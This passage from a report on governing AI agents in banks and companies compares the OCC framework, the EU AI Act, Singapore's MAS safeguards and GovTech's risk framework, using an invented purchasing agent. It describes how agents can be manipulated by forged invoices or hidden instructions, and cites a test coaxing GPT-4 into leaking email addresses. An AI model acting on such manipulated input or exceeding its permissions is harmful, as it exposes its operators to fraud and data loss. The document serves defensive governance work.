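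The OCC suggests that a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow. A bank may classify a use by those consequences, by how much agency the system has and by the degree of human oversight, rather than by how advanced the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. By that reasoning, the purchasing agent would need stronger controls when it gained access to the bank account, even if its language model stayed the same.

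Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists what a bank might document before it deploys an agent: what the agent is and is not designed to do, who may invoke it, which data and systems it may reach, what actions it could take, and when a person should review or suspend it. The framework distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves an action before it happens, from a human "on the loop", who monitors the agent and can intervene. It also covers customers' own agents that reach the bank through its ordinary channels. These agents would not appear in a register of the bank's own systems.

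Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework creates no enforceable standards and that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. A bank would still be wise to read it, since its examiner may use it to choose questions. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reports that examiners were already asking about AI in routine examinations by June.

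State regulators supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group has published its own questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State attorneys general have urged Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal exclusion (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's senior Democrat wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks. If examiners need stronger grounds to object, a bank's own risk tolerance matters more in practice, even though the law is the same.

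### Agent Reliability Profiles

In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), a group linked to the non-profit MLCommons, propose a way for banks to document their agents. The lead author, Mike Hsu, is a former acting head of the OCC. The group argues that the April exclusion gave banks flexibility but left them unsure what supervisors expect. They also fear that if a serious accident happened before there was a shared framework, regulators would respond with crude rules that blocked useful agents too.

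A profile describes one deployed agent, including its model, tools, credentials and owner. It includes a claim that the agent works reliably within stated limits, which are precise enough for a test to disprove the claim. The table shows the profile's main contents, with invented entries for the purchasing agent.

| Part of the profile | What it records | The purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy tier | How much the agent does alone, and who takes over when it cannot continue | T3: handles the whole purchase, but hands payments above $10,000 to a person |
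| Operational design domain | The setting in which the claim holds | Office supplies from approved suppliers in one country |
| Permitted actions | What the agent may do | Read quotations, place orders, pay invoices |
| Prohibited actions | What it must not be able to do | Edit suppliers' bank details, create sub-agents |
| Control envelope | The controls around the agent | Approval step, daily payment cap, log of every tool call |
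| Floors | Conditions the agent must pass, whatever its average performance | No attempt to pay an unapproved account |
| Evidence | The source of each entry | Settings, test results, approval logs |
| Validity | When the claim expires | After one month, or when the model, tools or permissions change |

Hsu and colleagues write the scope of a deployment *D* as

S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

where *T* is the autonomy tier, *O* the operational design domain, *A⁺* and *A⁻* the permitted and prohibited actions, and *C* the control envelope. If any of these changes, the old claim no longer covers the agent. The purchasing agent's new permission to edit bank details, which the risk register would have missed until its next review, would end the claim at once.

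The five autonomy tiers run from T0 to T4. A T0 agent only reads and suggests, and a T1 agent carries out single actions on request. A T2 agent completes multi-step tasks, but a person approves every material action. A T3 agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. A T4 agent acts without approval, while software blocks any action outside its limits. The tier depends on evidence from use as well as on settings. If the logs show that reviewers at T2 approve everything by reflex, the agent counts as T3. Hsu and colleagues say that a well-designed T4 agent may be safer than a T3 agent whose human supervisor has stopped paying attention.

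The profile also shows how strong its evidence is. At level 1, the bank compiles the profile from its documents and settings without running any tests. At level 2 it tests the agent itself, and at level 3 a qualified independent assessor runs the tests. Autonomy, domain, actions and controls each get a level, and the headline level is the lowest of the four:

L(headline) = min(L_T, L_O, L_A, L_C)

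If an assessor has verified the purchasing agent's permitted actions at level 3, but the bank has never tested the daily cap or the other controls, the headline level is 1. This prevents a bank from using good evidence about one part of an agent to advertise the whole. Agents that an assessor has tested in a shared environment get a separate label, so that people can compare results between banks.

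A risk committee could use profiles as an inventory of its agents and set its risk appetite in the same terms, for example by allowing no agent to move funds without approval. Supervisors could compare similar agents at different banks and look for outliers. Hsu and colleagues also propose a profile for whole platforms on which employees build agents. BNY, a US bank, reports that 20,000 employees are building agents on its platform. One platform profile would limit what all those agents can do. This would save work, but a flaw in the platform profile would undermine every profile that relies on it.

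Nobody has yet shown that the profiles work. The September 2026 paper is a working draft with two detailed but illustrative examples, and its next step is to compile profiles for real deployments. The first test will be whether two institutions describe the same agent in the same words. The programme includes a point at which to stop if profiles cost too much or do not help anyone decide. Banks and vendors have an incentive to choose flattering classifications. A bank could use the structure now as a detailed attachment to a register entry, but it should not treat a completed profile as proof that an agent is fair, legally compliant or secure against attack.

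### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding and applies across industries. It bans a few practices, sets heavy requirements for "high-risk" systems and transparency requirements for some others, and leaves most of the rest alone. According to Dhiman, a system's category depends mainly on its intended purpose. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in areas such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and essential services, including creditworthiness assessments. Annex I covers AI used as a safety component in products EU law already regulates.

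Buying office supplies is not among these areas, so the purchasing agent would probably not be high-risk. If the human resources department used the same agent to rank job applicants, even for a single vacancy, it probably would be. The size of the possible loss makes no difference, because the Act is meant to protect people's health, safety and rights, not the company's money. An agent that could pay out $5 million may therefore not be subject to the high-risk duties.

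A general-purpose agent fits this scheme badly because it has no single intended purpose. An employee might use the same software to compare printers one day and job applicants the next. Dhiman reports a wider criticism that the Act relies on a predefined list rather than the measured probability and severity of harm, and that its categories don't fit general-purpose AI well.

A company can reduce this uncertainty by limiting what the agent can do. If the purchasing agent cannot open the recruitment files, it is less likely to be put to a high-risk use, so least privilege also helps keep the agent in its legal category. The Act also assigns duties by role, mainly to the provider that puts a system on the market and the deployer that uses it. A company that builds an agent, or repurposes one it bought, needs legal advice on which role it has.

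Several of the high-risk duties correspond to common agent controls. Article 9 requires a risk management system. The company could extend its risk register for this purpose, as long as the register covers harm to applicants as well as to the company. The logging duty requires records, which could include each tool the agent used and each approval it received. Article 14 requires human oversight, which an approval step and a stop function can support. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, so access limits and tests of how the agent handles hidden instructions are relevant to it.

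The Act is less specific about how much oversight is enough. Hsu and colleagues point out that it requires human oversight without defining a scale of autonomy, and that its procedures do not measure how reliably a deployed agent works. The organisation therefore has some discretion over how to meet the duty, but it must meet it whatever its risk appetite. It also cannot rely on an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate alone because, as Dhiman stresses, voluntary certification cannot replace legal conformity.

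The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed on 7 May 2026 to postpone them. Dhiman gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The first bans, and a duty to ensure that staff understand AI, have applied since February 2025. The postponed duties remain much the same. A company that now signs a three-year contract for a recruitment agent should ask for adequate logs and oversight functions at the start, because the contract will still be running when the duties take effect.

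### Singapore's financial regulator

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which supervises the country's financial institutions, proposed guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025 that explicitly cover AI agents. In July 2026, MAS and industry partners followed the proposal with a more technical document, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime*.

That document is a reference model for checks made before an agent's action goes through. As Hsu and colleagues describe it, the system checks the agent's identity, its delegated authority, and the institution's controls and risk thresholds. It then decides what to do with the action and records the decision in a log that shows any tampering. For the purchasing agent, the system would confirm before each payment that the agent was acting for the purchasing department and had not reached its limit. Institutions can still set different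 thresholds, but Hsu and colleagues consider the model more prescriptive about runtime controls than their own profiles, which describe whatever controls a bank has chosen.

### Excluding agents, covering them by general law or naming them

SR 26-2 excludes agents, the EU AI Act covers them through general rules, and the MAS and OCC documents name them. SR 26-2's exclusion makes sense if the existing practices were designed for something else. It defines a model as a method that produces quantitative estimates, and an agent that pays an invoice does more than estimate. Forcing agents into the old process could produce long validation reports that miss the risk of an agent making twenty small payments in one night. But the exclusion leaves each bank to invent its own approach, which is probably harder for small banks with few specialists.

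A general law can apply to a new technology before legislators define it. It also protects people even when a company would accept the risk on their behalf. This protection matters more for a recruitment agent than for the purchasing agent, whose mistakes mostly hurt its owner. The weakness is that the law assigns duties according to a list of purposes, while much of an agent's risk comes from its tools and permissions.

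Guidance that explicitly covers agents can address their tools and permissions directly, and a supervisor can revise it faster than a legislature can amend a law. The OCC describes its framework as a living document and intends to update it regularly, which weakens the argument that the technology is changing too fast for any guidance. But the OCC made the framework non-binding, which avoided the difficulty of writing a lasting minimum standard. A bank under pressure to cut costs could therefore ignore much of it until an examiner objected.

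These approaches can apply to the same agent. Suppose a bank uses one agent to assess borrowers in both the United States and the EU. From December 2027 its EU operation will need the Act's logging and human oversight, while its US operation must already obey lending law and may face questions based on the OCC's framework. The bank could run two versions of the agent, or use the EU controls in both places. It can choose between those options, or set a lower approval limit in either place, based on its risk appetite, but it cannot use risk appetite to justify switching off the logs in the EU.

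## Comparing agent controls with existing frameworks, clause by clause

A bank that must satisfy both US examiners and the EU AI Act can run a single approval step and record every requirement that step meets. To do this, it needs a mapping, which is a table that matches requirements in one framework to requirements or controls in another. A mapping also shows how much is missing from a company's existing rules, which helps the company decide whether to extend them or start a separate programme for agents.

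### How to make a mapping

The work has five steps:

1. List the agent's controls, one to a row. "A person approves any payment above $10,000" is specific enough to compare with other texts, but "human oversight" is not.
2. Look for a matching requirement in each framework or policy the company follows, and note the clause.
3. Mark the match. It is full if meeting the existing requirement would also put the agent's control in place. It is partial if the requirement has the same purpose but leaves out something the agent needs, and absent if nothing corresponds.
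4. Write new text only for what is absent. A partial match may need one more sentence in an existing policy, and a full match needs nothing.
5. Give each row an owner, and name the evidence that would show the control is in use.

The table applies steps 1 to 4 to the purchasing agent, with invented company policies.

| Agent control | Existing requirement | Match | What the company adds |
|---|---|---|---|
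| The agent has only the access its task needs | Access policy: least privilege for every account | Full | Nothing |
| Someone reviews that access whenever the model, tools or permissions change | Access policy: yearly review of every account | Partial | A list of changes that trigger a review |
| A person approves any payment above $10,000 | Finance policy: a manager approves employees' large payments | Partial | The agent's limit, and a rule that the approver must be a person |
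| The system logs every tool the agent uses | Logging policy: record log-ins and payments | Partial | Tool calls |
| The agent's payments stop at a daily cap | None | Absent | The cap, its amount and its owner |

Only one of the five controls is entirely new, and three need small additions.

Deciding whether an agent control matches an existing clause is the hard step, because two texts can agree in their wording and still rest on different assumptions. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Many organisations require two people to authorise a sensitive action, which works because two people bring different knowledge and seldom make the same mistake. Two agents trained on similar data may share blind spots and fall for the same malicious input. If one agent requests a payment and another approves it, the company may satisfy the wording of its two-approver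 rule but get much less protection from it. Whoever compares the clauses should therefore check whether the assumptions behind the existing requirement hold for agents.

Starting a mapping from the agent's controls will reveal controls that no framework requires, but the company must also start from the frameworks to find requirements for which it has no control. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) ran such a check on the AI risk catalogue of their auditing company, Eticas. They searched it for each of the twelve risk areas in NIST's profile for generative AI. The catalogue covered seven directly, four partially and one, intellectual property, not at all. They left that gap open under a rule they call "named gaps over weak matches". A company would do well to copy the rule, since people rarely recheck a row that someone has marked as covered.

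### How well the main frameworks cover agents

In August 2026, Dhiman published a mapping of ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and the EU AI Act. Dhiman used document analysis to extract each framework's principles, roles, controls and evidence requirements, then matched them and grouped the results into eight domains that should stay stable when deadlines and annexes change. The table shows the six domains that bear most directly on agents and adds a column for the purchasing agent. The other two are organisational accountability and data governance.

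| Domain | EU AI Act | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk and impact assessment | Article 9 | Map and Measure | Clause 6.1 | Register entry for forged invoices |
| Transparency and records | Articles 11–13 and 50 | Accountability and transparency | Documented information | Log of tool calls |
| Human oversight | Article 14 | Govern; roles of people and AI | Annex A oversight controls | Approval step |
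| Robustness and security | Article 15 | Safety, security and reliability | Annex A lifecycle and security controls | Access limits |
| Monitoring in use | Articles 72 and 73 | Manage | Clauses 9 and 10 | Review after each change |
| Suppliers and other third parties | Supply-chain duties | Value chain | Annex A supplier controls | Contract with the agent's vendor |

Every row has an entry for every framework, but Dhiman warns against treating the three as interchangeable. The Act regulates systems and the parties responsible for them, the NIST framework organises the work of managing risk, and the ISO standard governs the organisation's processes. One control may therefore need several records. For example, an oversight policy could satisfy an ISO auditor, but Article 14 would also require proof that a particular high-risk system has oversight built in.

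The same system can also receive different risk ratings under different frameworks. The purchasing agent is probably not high-risk under the Act, so Article 14 would not apply to it, even though the company's own assessment might rate it as one of its most serious risks. A recruitment tool can be high-risk under the Act but receive a low risk rating from the company because it performs well in tests. Dhiman recommends recording each rating separately, because averaging them could obscure a legal duty when the measured risk is low. Under Article 40 of the Act, systems that meet certain European standards will eventually be presumed to comply with the law. Until those standards exist, a match in the table has no such legal effect.

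Nobody has tested the scheme in an organisation. Dhiman illustrates it with a clinical decision-support system and a credit-scoring system, but neither is an agent or comes from a real deployment. Dhiman concludes only that all three frameworks partially cover agents.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues quantified that partial coverage. Eticas staff manually compared the catalogue's eight public categories with 18 laws, standards and other catalogues, and graded each match. The table shows how many frameworks received each grade for three of the categories.

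| Category of risk | Close or exact match | Weaker match | No match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic AI | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Governance | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Security and misuse | 11 | 2 | 5 |

The EU AI Act and the NIST framework are the two weaker matches for agentic AI, and ISO/IEC 42001 has no match. Three of the five close matches were written for agentic AI: AIUC-1, a certification standard; a Cloud Security Alliance profile that extends the NIST framework; and a list of ten agent risks from the security group OWASP. The other two are IBM's AI Risk Atlas and AIR 2024, a catalogue of risks taken from government rules and company policies.

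Galdon Clavell and colleagues attribute the gap to the age of the documents. The binding rules and the main standards date from before agents were common or while they were emerging, and they write that direct coverage begins only in 2025. AIR 2024 is an exception, which their own table counts as a close match. The general pattern still holds, and they conclude that assessing an agent against the EU AI Act or ISO/IEC 42001 will be partial and must be supplemented with one of the newer documents.

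However, the count makes the gap look wider than it would be for the purchasing company. The agentic category contains only risks specific to agents, such as unintended actions through tools and failures that spread between agents. Unauthorised access belongs under security and misuse, and audit trails belong under governance. ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework both have close matches in those two categories, so most of the purchasing agent's controls would have a counterpart. The gaps would concern chains of actions and groups of agents, which is also why the daily cap was the one control with no match in the company's own policies.

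Eticas sells AI audits, and gaps in the standards give customers a reason to buy them. The authors disclose this commercial interest. Eticas's auditors made the matches and treat them as tentative. The grades are informed opinions about texts, and another team could reasonably grade some matches differently.

### When a vendor grades its own product

Microsoft's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2026) compares the NIST framework with the company's open-source Agent Governance Toolkit, which developers can use to apply policies, approval steps, usage limits and logs to agents. The assessment, dated 14 July 2026, covers 19 headings, from Govern 1 to Manage 4. A heading counts as fully addressed if production-ready code with tests and documentation meets it, as partially addressed if the main capabilities exist but have documented gaps, and as a gap only if no code or documentation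 addresses it.

The scorecard lists 12 headings as fully addressed, 7 as partially addressed and none as gaps, but the individual ratings add up to 13 full and 6 partial. The difference may come from Measure 3, on tracking risks, which Microsoft rates as full while noting a limitation. The toolkit builds a baseline of each agent's normal behaviour to detect departures from it, but keeps that baseline only in memory and loses it when the session ends. If the purchasing agent drifted towards one expensive supplier over several weeks, a baseline that restarted each morning might not reveal it.

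Microsoft is open about other weaknesses:

- The toolkit has no tests for bias or fairness, and it finds personal data by matching text patterns, without a trained model.
- It has no means of managing people's consent or their requests to see their data.
- It does not evaluate the accuracy of the underlying model.
- It shows compliance at one moment but not the trend over time.
- It measures the delay that its checks add, but not whether their benefits justify their cost.

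The definition makes gaps rare, so their absence means little. The toolkit gets a partial rating under the heading on workforce diversity and expertise for its contributor guide, code of conduct and similar documents. A purchasing company learns nothing about its own staff from these. Microsoft itself describes that heading as mainly an organisational obligation, outside the usual scope of such a toolkit.

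The opening disclaimer rightly calls the document an internal self-assessment, "NOT a validated certification or third-party audit", and tells organisations to make their own assessments with qualified auditors. The document is still useful because most ratings cite particular files in public code, so a buyer's engineers can check whether the approval feature exists. They would then have to check whether their own company has switched it on, and for which payments, since a company could install the whole toolkit without ever setting a limit.

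Even an independent mapping would show only that texts correspond to each other or to features. Galdon Clavell and colleagues map one risk, the leakage of personal data, to seven frameworks, and then grade published test results for GPT-4-0314, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. The testers placed email addresses in the model's context and tried to get the model to reveal them. It revealed none with no example of a disclosure, but revealed the address in 51% of trials after one example and 84% after three. The matches to the seven frameworks were the same in all three cases, so an auditor could use them to decide what to test but would need the test to find out how often the model leaked data.

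### The case for extending existing frameworks

Gekker and colleagues, mostly from the research organisation RAND and AI security companies, argue most directly for extending existing frameworks. They consider the NIST framework and ISO/IEC guidance strong foundations, but less specific about systems that keep making decisions, remember earlier steps and may gain new powers after launch. They want organisations to build agent safeguards into enterprise-wide governance "rather than creating isolated or duplicative controls".

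The proposal keeps the familiar parts of risk management and extends each to cover agents. The scope would state which tools an agent may use and which decisions it may make. Risk analysis would follow how the agent plans and acts over many steps, instead of judging single outputs. Tests would include conflicting goals and incomplete information. Certain new abilities, such as creating sub-agents or changing system settings, would automatically trigger a review or an audit. The purchasing company could add that trigger to the change reviews its IT department already holds, without setting up another committee.

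Duplicate controls take time to write, and they can conflict. Suppose the finance department sets the approval limit at $10,000 and a separate agent programme sets it at $25,000. Engineers can configure only one figure, so the company would breach one of the two policies. If finance later lowered its limit, someone would have to remember to update the second document too.

Gekker and colleagues also argue that standards work best when people design them as an integrated whole, yet they recommend a prototype risk framework specifically for agents. These positions are in some tension, because a company could end up with the prototype as one more document to map. They try to avoid this by describing it as a practical blueprint that links agents' risks to established functions, rather than a new compliance standard.

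The evidence for the proposal is expert opinion. Fourteen experts at a workshop rated the importance of possible projects, and seven others estimated how much effort each would take. The organisers then divided each project's importance by its effort and by the number of existing projects plus one. A risk management framework for agents came tenth for importance and fourth on the resulting score. The experts rated the need for such a framework but did not compare companies that extended their existing programmes with companies that built separate ones. The argument against duplication comes from specialist contributors to that part of the report.

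Some authors also have a commercial interest in agent controls. Of the companies involved, Irregular sells security assessments and audits, and Watertight AI develops tools for monitoring agents. Gekker and colleagues disclose both interests, and RAND asked its independent reviewers to check whether these had influenced the recommendations. The interests could inflate the estimated need for agent controls, but they give less reason to favour extending old frameworks over writing new ones, since a vendor could sell tools for either.

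A company can largely decide from its own mapping whether to extend its existing policies or write a separate technical standard for agents. If most rows are full or partial matches, as they probably would be for a single purchasing agent, extending the policies takes less work. If the company runs dozens of agents that delegate tasks to one another, many more rows will be blank, and a separate standard may be easier to maintain than additions scattered over ten policies.

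### One control through every layer

The table traces the control "a person approves any payment above a set limit" from the frameworks down to the evidence to show how the layers fit together.

| Layer | Entry for the approval step | Match |
|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | Manage, as a response to a risk; Govern, for the policy that sets the limit | Partial |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Annex A oversight controls, with the limit as the company's own addition | Partial |
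| Security controls | Access Control, and Audit and Accountability | Partial |
| Risk register | Entry PA-1, forged invoices | Not applicable |
| Evidence | Policy, system setting, approval records and test results | Not applicable |

Published mappings differ on which NIST function applies. Microsoft lists its approval workflow under Manage 1, which covers responding to risks, while Dhiman places human oversight partly under Govern. Both are reasonable, because the approval step responds to the risk of a bad payment, and setting the limit and deciding who may approve are governance. The company can record both functions. The match is partial because the framework leaves the company to set the limit.

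Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company would enter the control in its Statement of Applicability. The entry might read: "Included. A named buyer approves any payment by the purchasing agent above $10,000. Reason: risk PA-1." The standard's annex describes oversight only in general terms, so the company specifies which payments need approval, above what amount, and by whom.

For the security layer, NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025), the source of the purchasing agent's register fields, suggests sorting risks by the control families in SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. The approval step fits Access Control because it restricts what the agent's account can do, and the record of each approval fits Audit and Accountability. NIST also separates security controls, which protect systems and information, from internal controls, which help an enterprise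 achieve and monitor its objectives. Payment approval serves both purposes, so the finance and security departments may each list it. The mapping should show that they are relying on the same step, because a manager could otherwise count one safeguard twice.

The register entry then needs rechecking, because its residual risk of $1,000 a year was based on a single forged invoice. With twenty invoices, it would be $20,000, the same as without the control. The entry below adds a daily cap of $20,000 to limit the loss and assumes that the buyer notices the fraud within a day.

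| Register field | Entry |
|---|---|
| ID and category | PA-1, Access Control |
| Risk description | Forged invoices lead the agent to pay a supplier that does not exist |
| Current exposure | 10% × $200,000 = $20,000 a year |
| Response | Reduce: approval above $10,000, and a daily cap of $20,000 |
| Response cost | 300 approvals a year × 10 minutes × $60 an hour = $3,000 |
| Residual risk | 10% × $20,000 = $2,000 a year |
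| Target residual risk | No more than $5,000 a year |
| Risk owner | Head of purchasing |
| Status | Both controls in use |

The target, an optional field that NIST suggests, is the level of risk the organisation wants to reach. Here the two controls meet it, and they reduce expected losses by $18,000 a year for $3,000 of buyers' time. Mapping each control separately would not have shown that the approval step depends on the cap.

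An auditor would probably ask the company for:

- the policy that sets the limit, with its date and the name of the person who approved it
- the matching setting in the payment system, and a history of changes to it
- records for a sample of payments above $10,000, showing that a person approved each one before the money left
- a test in which someone submits a payment of $10,001 without approval and the system refuses it
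- a search for groups of payments just below the limit

The policy shows that the company intended to have the control, and the other items show whether it works. The company can use the same file for an ISO audit, an internal review and a customer's questionnaire. Dhiman expects this reuse to be the main saving from a single set of controls. The file should also include rejections and the time reviewers took, since a buyer who clicked "yes" 300 times without reading could also produce a perfect set of approval records.

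### From fifty agents to one line

The purchasing agent has its own register entry, but a board cannot read an entry for every agent in the company. *Staging Cybersecurity Risks for Enterprise Risk Management and Governance Oversight* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025), another report in the same NIST series (IR 8286), explains how to combine the registers of single systems. It covers cybersecurity risk in general, and this section extends it to agents.

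The process has three stages. In aggregation, a risk manager collects all the entries in one place and gives each an identifier that leads back to the original register, so that PA-1 remains recognisable as the purchasing agent's first risk. In normalisation, the manager puts the entries into a common format. If one department rates likelihood as high, medium or low and another uses numbers, the manager needs a rule for converting between them. The manager can also merge columns, such as by multiplying likelihood by impact to get a single exposure figure, and drop columns that the next level does not need.

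During analysis, the manager combines similar risks, removes those too small to report, and examines cases where two departments treat the same risk differently. Each combined entry needs an owner senior enough to have authority over all of it. Quinn and colleagues suggest combining the ratings into three estimates: the lowest value as the best case, the highest as the worst case, and the mean of the rest as the most likely. The results go into an enterprise cybersecurity register and then into the register for all risks, which feeds the enterprise risk profile.

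Suppose the company now has fifty agents that can pay invoices. Forty-nine have the approval step and the daily cap, so a successful fraud would cost at most $20,000. One, in a small foreign branch, has neither and could lose $200,000. The combined entry would give the impact as $20,000 at best, $20,000 most likely and $200,000 at worst. It still shows the worst case, but a reader cannot tell whether only one agent could lose that much or any of the fifty could. If the manager has dropped the column describing each agent's controls, nobody at the higher level can see that a simple change in one branch would remove most of that potential loss.

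To fix this, Quinn and colleagues suggest that the manager list the same risk once for each response, with the number of systems using that response. The register would then show 49 agents under "reduce" and one under "accept", which should prompt a question about the branch.

A connection between the agents is harder to preserve in a combined entry. Suppose the branch adopts both controls, so that each of the fifty agents has a 10% chance per year of one $20,000 fraud. The expected loss is 50 × 10% × $20,000 = $100,000 a year. The combined entry would show that figure whether the agents fail separately or together, even though the two cases are very different.

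| | Each agent fails independently | One flaw affects all fifty |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $100,000 a year | $100,000 a year |
| Most likely year | Five frauds, costing $100,000 | No fraud |
| Bad year | Less than a 1% chance of losing more than $200,000 | A 10% chance of losing $1 million |

Fifty agents from different vendors might come closer to the left-hand column. If they all run on the same language model, a forged invoice that gets past one may get past many, and the company moves towards the right-hand column. A board that would accept a steady loss of $100,000 might refuse a one-in-ten chance of losing $1 million. NIST warns that enterprises commonly treat complex systems as a single source of risk without understanding the connections within them, as a company would if it gave fifty agents one line.

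The change of owner can cause trouble too. The head of purchasing knows what the purchasing agent does and can switch it off. A finance director who owns the combined line may have authority over all fifty agents but know little about any of them, and may not hear that one has gained permission to edit suppliers' bank details. Quinn and colleagues therefore want an owner who has both the authority to manage the risk and constant knowledge of relevant conditions, and they want the choice of owner reviewed regularly. They also insist that managers keep full access to the original entries, because a summary should not stop anyone from examining a particular decision.

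The company could reduce these losses by grouping agents according to what might make them fail together. Agents with the same model, tools and limits could share an entry, while an agent with unusual permissions would keep its own. The shared model would also get an entry, which would list the worst loss across all fifty agents as its impact and name an owner who can suspend them all at once.

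## Scoring agents and choosing controls by risk tolerance

A company with fifty agents cannot debate every entry in its risk register from scratch, so it needs common scales for rating risks and a rule for which ratings require a control. Two companies can use the same scales and list of recommended controls but end up with different safeguards, because each sets the rule to suit its own risk tolerance.

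The responsible AI team at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, put a detailed method of this kind online in July 2025, the *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework*. In December, *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) described the method in full and applied it to two imaginary agents.

### From an agent's abilities to a list of risks

Staff first describe the agent's components, design and capabilities. Components are a single agent's language model, tools, instructions and memory. Design covers how several agents fit together, what each may access and how the organisation monitors them. Capabilities are the actions the system can carry out by itself. Khoo and colleagues list thirteen capabilities in three groups: cognitive (such as planning and delegating), interaction (from conversation to business transactions) and operational (running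 code, managing files and changing system settings).

The main novelty is the emphasis on capabilities. Khoo and colleagues argue that controls written for each tool would soon be out of date, because many tools do the same job and a single tool can do many jobs. If the purchasing company replaced one search service with another, the agent would keep the same capabilities and most of the same risks. But connecting the agent to the bank account would give it the capability for business transactions, with the risks that brings.

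Staff then ask how each element could fail and what harm would follow. The three failure modes are: the agent performs badly or pursues the wrong aim, an outsider manipulates it, or a tool or resource breaks down. The possible harms fall into nine hazard categories, four for security and five for safety. A risk combines an element, a failure mode and at least one hazard. With the forged invoice, for example, an outsider manipulates the business transactions capability, leading to fraud. Other business losses fit the categories less well. An agent that orders 1,000 chairs instead of 100 has failed, but none of the nine categories is simple financial loss. Khoo and colleagues treat the categories as an aid to thinking and advise organisations to keep only risks that research or real cases support.

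The draft register contains 46 risks. Eighteen come from components and design and can apply to any agent, while the other 28 depend on particular capabilities. Staff use this register as a reference list when assessing each agent. It does not replace the company's own risk register, which records owners and dollar figures, so the company would still have to enter the risks that matter for the purchasing agent there.

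### Scores and the relevance threshold

Staff score each applicable risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood. Khoo and colleagues let each organisation decide exactly what the scores mean, but GovTech Singapore's *For Governance Teams*, a guide to adopting the framework, suggests definitions. The table gives shortened versions of them.

| Score | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Loss above $1 million, or major irreversible harm to people | Almost certain; needs only basic access |
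| 4 | $100,000 to $1 million, or some reversible harm to people | Likely; seen in comparable systems |
| 3 | $10,000 to $100,000, or minor reversible harm | Possible under specific but achievable conditions |
| 2 | Less than $10,000 and no harm to people | Unlikely; needs insider knowledge or unusual skill |
| 1 | Minimal | Rare; needs a highly unlikely combination of events |

The forged-invoice risk scores 4 for impact because it could cost the company $200,000. Its likelihood is harder to score. The company's register estimates it at 10% a year, which suggests a 2, but anyone with an email account can send a forged invoice, which fits the description of a 5.

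The organisation then sets a relevance threshold based on its risk appetite. This threshold is the minimum impact and likelihood scores at which it requires a risk to be treated. GovTech gives sample rules for three kinds of organisation. The last two columns of the table show the results of applying them to the forged invoice, scored 4 for impact and 2 for likelihood, and to a rare catastrophe, scored 5 and 1.

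| Organisation | A risk is relevant if | Forged invoice | Rare catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative, such as a hospital or bank | Both scores are at least 3, or impact is at least 4 | Relevant | Relevant |
| Moderate, such as an online shop | Both scores are at least 3 | Not relevant | Not relevant |
| Aggressive, such as an early-stage startup | Impact is at least 4 and likelihood at least 3, or impact is 5 | Not relevant | Relevant |

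The moderate organisation could therefore ignore a catastrophic risk that the aggressive one must treat. GovTech offers these rules only as illustrations, and the gap looks like an oversight. A company that adopts the moderate rule should add the aggressive rule's exception for an impact of 5. It should also reconsider the forged invoice, since an expected loss of $20,000 a year would receive no further attention under two of the three rules.

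### Three levels of control

Each risk in the register comes with recommended controls, and a risk that passes the threshold requires the organisation to consider them. Khoo and colleagues divide the controls into three levels:

- **Level 0, cardinal:** the organisation must adopt the control as written.
- **Level 1, standard:** it should adopt the control or adapt it in a meaningful way.
- **Level 2, best practice:** the control is recommended for high-risk systems.

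About half of the 88 controls in the draft are at Level 0, including logging all of the language model's inputs and outputs. A company still needs to check the levels before adopting them. None of the four controls specific to business transactions is at Level 0. Asking the user to confirm a transaction is at Level 1, as is separating the agent that proposes a payment from the software that makes it. Fraud detection is at Level 2. Human approval for high-impact actions is at Level 1 for several risks, but a nearly identical control, for high-impact or irreversible uses of tools, is at Level 0. The purchasing company would have to decide which level applies to its approval step.

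Organizations can also adapt the same recommendation into different controls. For the Level 1 approval control, GovTech Singapore describes a company that uses the messaging service Slack. Transactions up to $1,000 go through with a notification, a manager approves larger ones, and a director approves those above $10,000. A financial firm might instead require two people to approve every transaction, with a further confirmation by text message above $50,000.

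The choice of controls depends on an organization's technical resources as well as its risk appetite. A large company might send its agents' logs to a central service and keep them for 90 days, while a small one might save them as daily files for its security team to review by hand each week. GovTech recommends a "comply or explain" approach, in which a team that does not use a recommended control explains why.

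The last step is to assess the residual risk. Khoo and colleagues expect it to remain significant, partly because filters trained on past attacks may miss new ones. They leave each organisation to decide how much is acceptable, and GovTech offers no standard template. The company could use the residual risk target in its own register, such as $5,000 a year for forged invoices.

### A research agent and a coding agent

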